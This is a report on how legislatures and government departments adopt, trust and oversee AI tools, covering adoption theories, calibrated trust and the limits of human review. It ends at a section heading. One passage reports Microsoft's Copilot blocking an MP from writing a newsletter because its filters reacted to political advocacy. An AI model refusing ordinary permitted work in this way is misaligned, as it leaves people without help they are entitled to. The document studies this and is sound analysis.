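# Adoption, trust and human oversight of AI tools in legislatures and public administration

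## What AI tools legislatures and governments use, and what adoption, trust and oversight mean

Legislatures and government departments depend on text and speech, such as bills, amendments, letters, case files, minutes and evidence from the public. Both now use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce and sort this material, and much of that use is new. France's digital directorate keeps an admittedly incomplete list of 141 AI products in government. About half of them date from 2024 or 2025, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by three government inspectorates. About 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary figures in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments.

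Providing an AI tool does little to ensure that staff will use it or oversee it well. They may ignore it, or prefer one that nobody approved. They may check its output too lightly, or spend so long checking that they save no time. An official who spots an error may have no way to correct it.

### What the tools do

Transcription is one of the older uses. Spain's Senate has automated the transcription of its sessions since 2020, according to the IPU's *Introducing the AI Maturity Framework* (2026). In the German Bundestag, about 250 users had transcribed 2,344 hours of meetings by 2025 with Whisper, a speech-to-text tool, according to deputy secretary general Albin's *From AI Use Cases to AI Transformation* (2026). Replacement lists then automatically correct names and technical terms. The French interior ministry has a transcription tool for interviews with child victims, where a transcription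 error could end up in an official report.

Search tools find documents by similarity or meaning as well as by exact words. The UK House of Commons uses one to catch repeated questions to ministers. Davies, a senior clerk of the House, reports in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026) that members have lately submitted sometimes 500 or more written questions a day, compared with a historical average of around 300. According to an official reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), the tool lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar, and staff then judge whether the rule against repeating an answered question applies.

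House of Lords staff have built a trial system that summarises the written evidence committees receive. The British government's Consult tool does similar work on public consultations. AI is also used for drafting, which ranges from routine letters to bills. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has tested generative AI that helps draft legislation and checks it against existing law. Apolitical's *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation* dates the project to 2024. India's lower house uses a platform called Bhashini for translation, and its accuracy on legislative language is improving, according to the IPU's *Innovation Tracker issue 26*.

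An opposition party may try to slow a bill down by tabling a great many amendments that differ by only a few words, which makes sorting them a substantial task. The IPU's *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments* describes software that the Senate introduced as an experiment to handle such peaks. Under the procedure in the Senate of Italy's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* (2024), a staff member selects the texts, the software groups them by similarity, and the same person reviews the groups.

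The main users of case scoring are departments and agencies. The French family allowance fund runs a statistical model that rates each case for the risk of overpayment or fraud, and staff use the ratings to choose which cases to audit first.

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps and takes actions without a person approving each one. The UK Parliament built one to sort a member's incoming email, forward constituents' problems to a caseworker automatically and draft replies to campaign letters, but cost and complexity kept it out of live use. Davies lists it among four "agent" pilots. The other three mostly answer questions from a set of documents, such as the staff handbook, so the label "agent" is a poor guide to how much a tool does on its own.

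### How errors reach the public

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, images or code in response to a request. A decision-support system scores or ranks individual cases, or recommends what to do about them, and an official then decides.

A generative tool may produce a plausible but false statement (a "hallucination") or leave out something important. The error usually spreads only if somebody passes the document on, as when a clerk circulates a summary, a member quotes it in debate or a minister signs a drafted letter. Any of these people could catch the error, and they can normally still check the document against the original evidence. But the harm is often spread in small amounts across many people, who may not notice it. A witness whose argument was left out of a committee briefing, for example, will probably never find out. Chatbots that answer citizens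 directly are an exception because no official reads the answers first. Cunéo and colleagues found that foreign administrations use these chatbots less widely than internal tools and regulate them more strictly.

A mistake in decision support affects a particular person. If the family allowance fund's model overestimates the risk in one file, that family is audited. The official sees a rating but has no source text to check it against. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on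 Human Rights warned that people are often unaware of AI that affects them, and that its scale and speed can spread harm widely before anyone reacts.

The categories overlap in practice. Staff at France's public employment service can use a tool to search a jobseeker's file in ordinary language. An omission in the answer may affect what an adviser does about that jobseeker, just as an error in a score can. Even the modest Commons duplicate finder works as decision support, because a member could lose a question if the clerk accepted a bad match.

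### Adoption, trust, reliance and oversight

Suppose a committee clerk has 400 written submissions on a housing bill and a hearing in two days. She turns to a summariser.

Individual adoption is the use of AI at work by a member of staff, whether or not the employer has provided or approved it. If a parliamentary staff member pastes submissions into a chatbot that her parliament has not approved, that is also shadow AI. Organisational adoption is the institution's own decision to provide, approve or build a tool. Individuals often start using AI before their institution adopts it. Manuel Pereira, IT director of Spain's Senate, told an IPU webinar that informal use there preceded any governance. Rahmoune reported in *Les députés européens utilisent de plus en plus l'IA* (2026) that members of the European Parliament were already using AI, including for amendments, when worries about reliability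 and confidentiality led the institution to launch its own platform. An institution can also approve a tool before staff are ready to use it. Albin asked what good AI applications are if staff leave them unused "out of ignorance or fear".

Shadow AI is hard to count. Cunéo and colleagues suggest that up to 40% of French public officials could be using it, but the survey behind that figure covered only local authority staff. Participants in the IPU's meeting of 23 parliaments saw widespread shadow AI partly as a sign that official tools may not be meeting people's needs.

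A clerk trusts an AI summariser if they believe it will do a given task reliably, and relies on it if they act on its output, for instance by drafting the chair's questions from the summary. This distinction comes from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in automation*. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow.

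Trust and use do not always go together. With 400 submissions to read in two days, the clerk may use a summary that she considers mediocre. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". Or she may think highly of the tool but not use it, because only six submissions matter and she can read those faster than she can upload the rest. Lee and See similarly explain that operators who trust a machine may not switch it on because they lack the time or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

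Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. The corresponding behaviours are misuse (relying on the tool inappropriately) and disuse (rejecting help that works). If the summariser reports each witness's position accurately but garbles figures, a clerk with calibrated trust accepts the positions and looks up the figures. Trusting it moderately on everything would mean too little trust in the positions and too much in the figures.

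Calibration can also become outdated when a model is replaced. One parliament told the IPU's meeting that its provider had switched off the model it was using, so staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. They could no longer rely on what they had learned about the old model's weaknesses.

People who rely on AI tools can show automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. They can also show selective adherence, which is following advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, such as a group stereotype. For example, a clerk shows selective adherence by accepting an unflattering summary of what landlords said but rechecking an unflattering summary of what tenants said.

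None of this gives her control. She may rightly trust the summariser but be unable to correct it, perhaps because the system sends each summary straight to members and has no edit function. Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes it as actively supervising a system and assessing its outputs, with the option to override, suspend or disregard them. The EDPS had decisions about individuals in mind, but the same elements apply to a summary.

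A human in the loop is a specific form of oversight, in which a person must approve each output or decision before it takes effect. An "approve" button puts the clerk in the loop. Whether her approval is worth anything depends on conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). In their account she needs all four of the following:

- causal power: she can change the summary or hold it back;
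- epistemic access: she can find out enough to judge it, for instance which submission a sentence came from;
- self-control: she is in a fit state to act on purpose, which exhaustion might prevent;
- fitting intentions: she is trying to catch mistakes, and is not simply clearing her desk.

The EDPS adopted Sterz and colleagues' list but replaced self-control with "agency". It added that operators have agency only if they can override the system without fear of consequences, which shifts some of the burden from the operator to the employer.

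An AI agent that waited for human approval at every step would save little work. Participants in the IPU's meeting proposed requiring approval only at critical decision points. They also wanted institutions to decide, before deploying an agent, who will supervise it, how, and at which steps.

### How a legislature differs from a department

In a government department, senior officials can choose a tool, require staff to use it and forbid alternatives, and a minister answers to parliament for the results. This chain of command makes oversight easier to organise but also easier to undermine. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. Management set volume targets, and many staff processed notices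 without proper review, according to the EDPS. The automation was crude by current standards, but the pressure on reviewers had little to do with the technology.

A legislature's hundreds of elected members are not its employees, so a clerk cannot order them to use the approved chatbot. Several parliaments at the IPU's meeting raised the problem of members who buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any institutional contract or data-processing framework. Accountability also works differently than in government departments. When the MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how accurate the Commons duplicate finder was, his question went to the House of Commons Commission, the body responsible for running the House. UK Parliament's published answer shows that another MP, Nick Smith, replied on the Commission's behalf, with no minister involved.

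The clerk belongs to the parliamentary administration, the permanent, politically neutral staff who serve a legislature, as distinct from members and their own staff. She works for both the government's supporters and its opponents on the same committee, and she cannot do her job without the confidence of both. If her summary leaves out evidence that helps one side, that side may suspect bias even if the cause was a software fault. Office software also does not always suit a legislature. Microsoft's Copilot assistant blocked one MP from writing a newsletter. Davies links this to safety filters that react to anything resembling political advocacy, as much of members' writing does.

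Legislatures also handle unpublished material, such as draft committee reports and private deliberations, that can fall under parliamentary privilege. These are the legal protections and powers that let a legislature control its own proceedings, and disclosing such material early can break its rules. The UK Parliament paused its full rollout of Copilot because the assistant's use of document-sharing links might have exposed privileged papers to people with no right to see them. Canada's House of Commons made on-premises operation a criterion for its transcription software, partly to protect private meetings, as Frappier and Evraire explained in *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions* (2026).

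Departments also hold confidential information, such as tax and medical records, but a legislature must also be able to keep its papers from the government it scrutinises. Professor Palmirani, whom Apolitical quotes on the Italian drafting project, asked how the separation of powers would survive if ministries and members of parliament wrote law with the same tool.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

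Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause. Researchers vary the quality of the AI's advice and record what participants do with it. But participants seldom face real consequences, and the measurements are less clear than the concepts. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. By that measure, the clerk with two days to spare would appear to trust the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that agreement also does not show that the advice changed anything, since the clerk might have reached the same view without it.

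Evaluated trials, which put a tool into working offices for weeks or months, can show whether staff use it and what they think they gain. To show an actual gain, a trial needs a comparison group or independent timing. Albin concedes that isolated AI tools have so far made individuals' workload feel lighter, while objective measurement remains a problem. Surveys reach many more people and suit questions about how common a practice is, but they record what respondents are willing to admit. Reports from inside institutions describe failures and reasons that a questionnaire would miss, such as the sharing links that delayed Copilot. However, their writers often have a stake in the project, and Davies has noticed that different groups regularly give different accounts of the same project.

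Records of live use show how officials actually behave. A common measure is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that officials change. A low rate can mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped looking, so someone has to find out independently which recommendations were wrong. The EDPS suggests planting deliberate anomalies, where this would harm no one, and recording whether operators catch them. Written rules show who must check what, and with what authority, but only observation can establish whether a clerk reads each summary before approving it.

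## Theories of why staff take up a tool and keep using it

The committee clerk with 400 submissions decides whether to try her summariser on the housing bill and, some months later, whether to use it again for the next bill. Researchers who study workplace software explain the first decision by what people expect of a tool, and the second by how the tool compared with those expectations. Other theories start with the institution, since the clerk may have no approved summariser to try. All these theories predate generative AI. They were developed to explain use, and offer much less on whether the clerk checks the summaries.

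### The day the tool arrives: the Technology Acceptance Model

Fred Davis developed the Technology Acceptance Model in the 1980s. In this model, the beliefs that a tool will improve one's work (perceived usefulness) and that using it will take little effort (perceived ease of use) together influence the intention to use it, which leads to use.

In both studies in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989), perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with use than perceived ease of use did. Ease correlated with current use at 0.45 in the first study and with future use at 0.59 in the second. Davis's regressions suggested that ease may increase use by making a tool seem more useful. For example, a summariser that takes an hour to set up for each batch of submissions looks less useful than one that takes a minute.

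Davis measured each belief with six statements, which MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness* describes, and respondents rated them on a seven-point scale. Researchers now reword such statements for AI. For a Copilot trial in North Carolina's transport department, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, used items such as these:

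- usefulness: "Using Microsoft 365 Copilot will improve my job performance."
- ease of use: "Learning to operate Microsoft 365 Copilot will be easy for me."
- intention: "I intend to use Microsoft 365 Copilot regularly for my work."
- trust: "I believe Microsoft 365 Copilot will provide reliable outputs or recommendations."

Trust is an addition to Davis's model, and the measure of it is rather coarse. None of the four trust statements refers to a specific task, and one is about sensitive data. A clerk who trusts Copilot with witnesses' positions but not with their figures cannot record that difference, so a high score cannot show that her trust is calibrated.

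All these statements are about the future, which suits the model's original purpose of helping designers evaluate a proposed system before anyone installed it (Davis, 1985). Staff can respond to the statements on the day a tool arrives, when many know it only from a demonstration or a colleague's opinion.

Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw tested the model in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). After 14 weeks, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions, while the effect of ease of use was small and faded with time. Intention correlated with use at 0.63, so it accounted for about 40% of the variation in use. Other factors, such as deadlines, access and habit, may explain much of the rest.

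### Six months later: the Expectation-Confirmation Model

By month six, the clerk can judge the tool from experience. Bhattacherjee built the Expectation-Confirmation Model for this stage in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001) and tested it on users of online banking. In the model, users compare their experience of a system with what they expected, and the degree to which it met their expectations is called confirmation. Confirmation raises satisfaction and changes how useful they think the system is. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness then determine whether they intend to keep using it. The model does not include ease of use.

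Suppose two clerks each save half a day with the summariser. The one who expected to save a day and a half is disappointed, while the one who expected little is pleased. Under Bhattacherjee's model, the pleased clerk is more likely to keep using the tool. Overselling a tool at launch may therefore attract first-time users but lose them later.

Jia, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers' continuance*, put numbers on the chain with a survey of 437 teachers who rated generative AI. Their path coefficients show how many standard deviations one variable moves when another moves by one, with the other predictors held constant:

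| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Usefulness | 0.63 |
| Confirmation | Satisfaction | 0.32 |
| Usefulness | Satisfaction | 0.47 |
| Usefulness | Intention to continue | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction | Intention to continue | 0.36 |

In the model, confirmation affects intention along three paths. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives 0.26 through usefulness, 0.12 through satisfaction, and 0.11 through usefulness and then satisfaction, or about 0.48 in total. But the teachers answered every question at one sitting, so the direction of these effects is assumed from the theory. A teacher who already likes AI may simply remember that it met her expectations.

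Studies that follow people over time are better, though they tend to be small. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues, 2026) followed developers at an Italian software company for six months. The developers had hoped to work faster, and 16 of the 17 who answered the second survey reported at least a slight gain in speed. Views on quality split, with 18% now thinking that AI made the software slightly worse. Most still used AI daily or several times a week. However, the first survey had 27 respondents, and people who had given up on the tools may have been less likely to answer the second.

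People may also rely on their initial expectations when a complex technology's performance is hard to judge, according to Newcastle University's reference page on *expectation confirmation theory*, the idea behind the model. Bad experiences also affect satisfaction more than good ones. A clerk using a summariser will notice an invented quotation, and one may put her off the tool for months. She probably won't notice a missing argument, because she would have to read the submission to find it. Her satisfaction depends on the errors she notices, so her continued use is weak evidence that the summaries are good.

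### Institutions, managers and colleagues

The technology-organisation-environment framework, which DePietro, Wiarda and Fleischer proposed in 1990, concerns adoption by organisations. TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework* summarises its three contexts. The technological context covers the equipment and processes an organisation already has and those available outside it. The organisational context includes size, centralisation, formal rules, spare resources and the links between employees. The environmental context covers the industry, competitors, the economy and regulation.

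Parts of this framework apply easily to a legislature. The Canadian House of Commons prefers transcription software that runs on its own premises, which reflects both the technology available and the need to protect private meetings. The role of competitors is harder to apply, since parliaments don't compete with each other for customers. A bigger problem is that the framework rules out very little. Its three contexts present "both constraints and opportunities", so a strict hierarchy might delay a tool by requiring six signatures or speed it up with one order, and either outcome would fit. The framework is therefore a poor basis for predictions, though it gives project teams a good checklist.

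*Integrating New Tools into Information Work* describes a traditional account in which an institution that has decided to adopt a tool goes through a period of disruption and then settles into a new routine. Institutions that adopt AI tools may not be able to settle, because a provider can withdraw a model at short notice.

Leaders can influence several of the variables above by choosing a tool that suits the work, giving staff time to learn it, making clear that they expect staff to use it, and deciding who answers for mistakes. Only the choice of tool changes what the tool can do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If We Build It, They Will Come* argues that in extreme cases no amount of managerial attention will get people to use a system, because its designers didn't plan for how it would be introduced.

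The clerk's manager may have to report adoption figures to her superiors while reassuring a team that fears for its jobs. Neither model of individual use includes a variable for her, although she controls much of what the clerk's beliefs depend on. If she passes down a usage target without reducing the workload, the clerk has a reason to use the summariser but no time to check its output. But if she shields the team from the target, they may not try a useful tool. She also decides whether staff spend the time they save on checking the output or on serving a second committee.

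Jia and colleagues tried to separate the influence of official pressure from that of peers. Official pressure had a coefficient of 0.12 on teachers' intention to keep using AI, professional norms 0.18 and imitation of colleagues 0.21. All three were well below the coefficient for usefulness, 0.41. In follow-up interviews, teachers said they became curious when colleagues showed them what they did with AI. Some also described people who tried it because it was fashionable and then stopped using it.

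Other studies found no such influence. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw found that social norms had no effect on intentions. Calefato and colleagues surveyed 154 developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms and found that perceived productivity was the best predictor of continued use, followed by enjoyment and ease of use. Neither social influence nor organisational support had a significant effect. One likely reason for the difference is that these developers used AI voluntarily, whereas Chinese schools are hierarchical and under policy pressure to adopt it. Government departments are more like the schools in this respect, while members' private offices are more like the software firms.

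The way social influence was measured may also explain part of the null result. Questions about social influence measure whether people who matter to you think you should use a tool, not whether colleagues help you learn it. Learning from colleagues would work by making the tool easier to use and more useful, so a statistical model that already includes ease and usefulness would show no separate effect of colleagues. Developers at the Italian company did swap tips, and one who seldom came to the office reported fewer such exchanges. The null result is therefore not evidence against peer learning, though it does count against expecting much from urging staff to use a tool.

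### How worries affect use

Neither of the two models has a variable for fear. Researchers can add one, or assume that worries work through the variables already there. The most plausible routes are these:

| Worry | Where it acts | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usefulness and ease, later confirmation | Checking uses up the time saved |
| Privacy | Ease and intention | Staff must strip out confidential details, or they avoid the tool |
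| Job loss | Intention | Staff hold back even from a tool that works |
| Loss of skill | Satisfaction | Staff work faster but regret what they no longer practise |
| Blame for errors | Intention | Staff avoid the tool, or use it and keep quiet |

Some evidence supports the route for accuracy. A teacher interviewed by Jia and colleagues said that "if I need to check everything again, it may not actually save time". Many of the Italian developers distrusted AI's answers and double-checked them but kept using AI, presumably because checking still took less effort than doing the work themselves. Continued use with checking is about the best an employer could hope for, but it would look like a problem in a questionnaire that covered only trust.

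Job loss differs from the others because the better the summariser performs, the more reason the clerk has to wonder what her department will need her for. In Davis's model, a tool's greater usefulness can only raise the intention to use it. But a member of staff who agrees that a tool would increase productivity may be worried by that increase.

Worry could also make people want to stop using a tool they are satisfied with. In *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026), unease about AI raised the intention to stop using it (coefficient 0.46), while satisfaction lowered that intention (−0.32). This complicates Albin's concern about ignorance and fear among Bundestag staff. Training can deal with ignorance, and a few weeks of use will teach a clerk how often the figures are wrong, but she still won't know whether her post will exist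 in five years or whether her superiors will stand by her after a mistake.

### Where the theories disagree

Theories differ on how experience with a tool should affect trust in it. If familiarity builds confidence, trust should rise with use. If noticed errors weigh more than unnoticed successes, it should fall. On the expectation-confirmation view, the change depends on people's initial attitudes, so enthusiasts should come to trust the tool less and sceptics more, while average trust stays the same. Shoghli and colleagues found roughly this pattern in North Carolina. But people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next regardless of what happens in between, so a convincing test needs a comparison group without the tool. It also needs a measure of the tool's accuracy, since a fall in trust is desirable if people trusted the tool too much at first.

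The institutional account implies that pressure from above, such as a mandate, raises use at least a little. If use depends on usefulness instead, a mandate should produce a burst of activity that fades once managers stop checking. Both explanations predict a rise while the mandate is in force, so log-in counts from that period can't distinguish between them. Better evidence would be how much staff use the tool some months after the mandate lapses, and what kinds of task they use it for.

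Consulting staff might increase their use of a tool in two ways. Staff who help choose a summariser may get a better one, such as one that links each sentence to its submission. Or they may only feel better about a tool that nobody changed. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw give reason to doubt that the second would increase use much. They found that attitudes accounted for only part of the effect of people's beliefs on their intentions, so usefulness mattered whether or not people liked the system. A study could compare offices where staff comments changed the tool with offices where managers collected comments but left the tool as it was. If use rises equally in both, the increase comes from staff feeling heard.

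All three tests require records of what people do. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured actual use of an email system instead of asking people how much they used it. The surveys by Jia and colleagues and by Calefato and colleagues measured only whether people intended to use a tool.

### Shadow AI and compulsory tools

Davis's model explains shadow AI well. A researcher in a member's office finds a chatbot useful and easy to use, intends to use it and then does, without any strategy, training or encouragement. Such use seriously challenges the view that adoption begins with leadership. In Spain's Senate and the European Parliament, informal use came first and the institutions responded to it. The technology-organisation-environment framework does not account for shadow AI at all, because it explains decisions made by organisations, and the researcher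 acted without one.

Leadership still influences use here, partly when it fails to provide support. If people turn to shadow AI because the official tool is missing or clumsy, some of the heaviest users may have the least support from their employer, which would weaken any correlation between support and use in a staff survey. Fear of blame may also affect what people admit more than what they do, so a ban could cut reported use without changing actual use. An approved tool also has to compete on how useful and easy staff find it. Better protection of confidential papers is a large benefit to the parliament, but it doesn't help staff finish a briefing sooner.

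Compulsory tools raise the opposite difficulty. If a benefits officer must open a risk score before closing a file, use is 100% whether she finds the score helpful or useless. Her intention to use the system therefore can't explain whether she uses it, and high usage doesn't show acceptance. Her beliefs may still affect how she uses it. She might study the score, ignore it, or copy it across because disagreeing means writing a justification. Robodebt's reviewers were in a similar position. More useful measures for such a system are how long officers spend on a file, when they depart from the score, and how often they are right to do so.

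## The argument over whether human review protects against errors

Policies on government algorithms often rely on officials to reject outputs that are wrong. A benefits officer, for example, may have to open a risk score before closing a file, but can usually still reject the score. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that officials mostly can't do this reliably, and that relying on them makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems. If he is right, having a clerk check the output of a parliament's AI summariser doesn't resolve concerns about the tool.

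### Green's argument

By human oversight Green means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. That is close to a human in the loop, and it leaves out public task forces and other ways of governing a system from above. His argument has three steps:

1. Policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
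2. People in that role can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, and they move blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it.

Green collected 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can evade a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". The last seven documents never define meaningful involvement precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information for themselves.

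For the second step, Green drew on experiments on automation bias and on evidence from policing and the courts. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. Officials may therefore both follow bad advice and reject good advice. In the studies Green cites, explaining an algorithm's output didn't help, and some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

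In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a difficulty behind these findings as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

Green illustrates the third step mainly with *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply. Requiring judges to use discretion settled the court's doubts without changing the tool.

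### Review is rarely the only safeguard

Green did not choose his documents at random. Ten concern American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare, tools he picked partly because they were controversial. Their makers and users had an obvious reason to stress that officials could overrule the tools.

Human oversight is also rarely the only safeguard. Green acknowledges that several of the policies also require checks on an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write that oversight under the EU's AI Act is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight as one layer of a larger system of risk management, because it can't address every risk.

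This weakens the first premise but does not refute it. Green found no policy that required an agency to test, before launch, how well its staff and the algorithm worked together. An accuracy test measures how often a summariser is wrong, but not how many of those errors the clerk would miss.

### Reviewers do catch some errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors, a finding Green himself cites. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack and correctly judged them false. His decision shows that a person can overrule a machine when the stakes are very high, but one case can't show how often people would.

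Green's claim is about reliability, so scattered successes don't refute it. How reliable a reviewer must be depends on the goal. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three, each more demanding than the last: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the person and the system do better together than either does alone. Green wants evidence that an algorithm improves human decisions, which is a demanding test. Many defenders of review would settle for a reviewer who removes a fair share of the errors at a reasonable cost. Some of the dispute over the second premise comes from these different standards.

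The task also matters. Green wrote mostly about predictions, and a judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year. A clerk reviewing a summary has the submission and can check a quotation by searching for it, which is much quicker than writing the summary herself. She can't search for an omitted argument she doesn't know about, so the second premise is weaker for invented quotations than for omissions.

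Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to describe more exactly what a reviewer does. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Her response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the same evidence. A reviewer with low sensitivity doesn't notice that a figure is wrong, while one with a strong bias against flagging errors thinks it looks odd but lets it go, perhaps because the hearing starts in an hour.

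Better links to the original text could raise reviewers' sensitivity to errors, but a reviewer who hesitates to flag errors for fear of causing delay needs a manager who will accept delay. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the account to unfair outputs, where the institution must first choose a standard of fairness before anyone can judge whether a flag was correct.

### An invented example: 1,000 summaries

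In an invented example, an AI summariser produces 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer flags 60% of the wrong summaries and 5% of the correct ones. On average, she catches 30 errors, misses 20 and flags 47.5 correct summaries, so about 39% of her flags are justified.

The supplier then improves the tool until only 10 summaries in 1,000 are wrong. The reviewer works as before and catches six of the 10. But she still flags about 50 sound summaries, so about 11% of her flags are justified. Suppose she then becomes less vigilant and catches only 30% of the errors.

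| | 50 wrong, catches 60% | 10 wrong, catches 60% | 10 wrong, catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Sound summaries flagged | 47.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Total flags | 77.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| Share of flags justified | 39% | 11% | 6% |

Members get better summaries than before, since seven errors reach them instead of 20. This improvement comes entirely from the tool making fewer errors. The reviewer now removes three of 10 errors, where she once removed 30 of 50. If she had stayed as alert as before, only four would have reached members. An institution that tracked only the errors reaching members would think its review was going well.

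A reviewer can also add errors, as Gaube and colleagues warn. Suppose she corrects every real error she flags but spoils some of the sound summaries by rewriting them. With the original tool, her review does more harm than good only if she spoils more than 63% of the sound summaries she flags. With the improved tool, that threshold falls to 12%, and to 6% after her vigilance slips. A reviewer who is useful with a poor tool can therefore do harm once the tool improves, even if she works in the same way.

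### Why control can weaken over time

The reviewer might become less vigilant as the tool improves, though the arithmetic doesn't make this inevitable. At first she raises 1.6 false alarms for every error she catches, but with the improved tool she raises more than eight. Each time she raises an alarm, she goes back to the submission and usually finds nothing wrong, so she has less and less reason to act on a suspicion.

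People are also poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, according to Gaube and colleagues, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A clerk who has read hundreds of housing submissions may notice when a summary attributes to a tenants' group something it is unlikely to have said. After two years of reading mainly summaries, she may no longer notice, and a newer colleague may never have had the chance to learn.

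Signal detection theory helps to tell these kinds of decline apart. Its standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of right outputs flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. At 60% and 5%, the reviewer's d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or 1.90. If her catch rate falls to 30% while she still flags 5% of the sound summaries, d′ is −0.524 + 1.645, or 1.12. She has become worse at telling wrong from right.

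But she could also catch only 30% of the errors with her sensitivity intact, if she became more reluctant to flag anything. With d′ still at 1.90, she would flag only about 0.8% of the sound summaries. Her total flags would fall from about 56 to about 11 per 1,000, and any manager who looked at the log would notice. When she loses sensitivity, her flags fall only from 55.5 to 52.5 per 1,000, which looks like ordinary variation, so this failure is harder to detect than reluctance to flag.

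### Better design and training

Green accepts that design could improve review but leaves open by how much. One promising idea is to have people make a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's suggestion. For example, a clerk could read a submission and note its main demands before opening the summary. Doing this for all 400 submissions would defeat the purpose of the tool, but doing it for 20 chosen at random would keep her in practice.

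The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which tested non-experts on a simulated medical task, a warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes inconsistent benefits from training reviewers and from showing them how confident the system is.

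Results may be mixed partly because training fixes only some of the ways review can fail. A course on automation bias may help a clerk notice a doubtful claim, but it can't give her access to the source or the power to correct the summary.

Reviewers who check one output at a time will also miss some errors. If a summariser cuts tenants' evidence more heavily than landlords', each summary may still look reasonable. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a "systemic" layer, in which developers or others watch for patterns across many outputs and can change the system, and a "compliance" layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. The clerk's job then includes reporting problems she can't fix to the people in those layers.

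All this narrows the second premise, because whether people can oversee an algorithm depends on the tool, the task and the arrangements around them. But it doesn't justify relying on a reviewer to approve an algorithm's output without testing whether she can catch its errors.

### Who takes the blame

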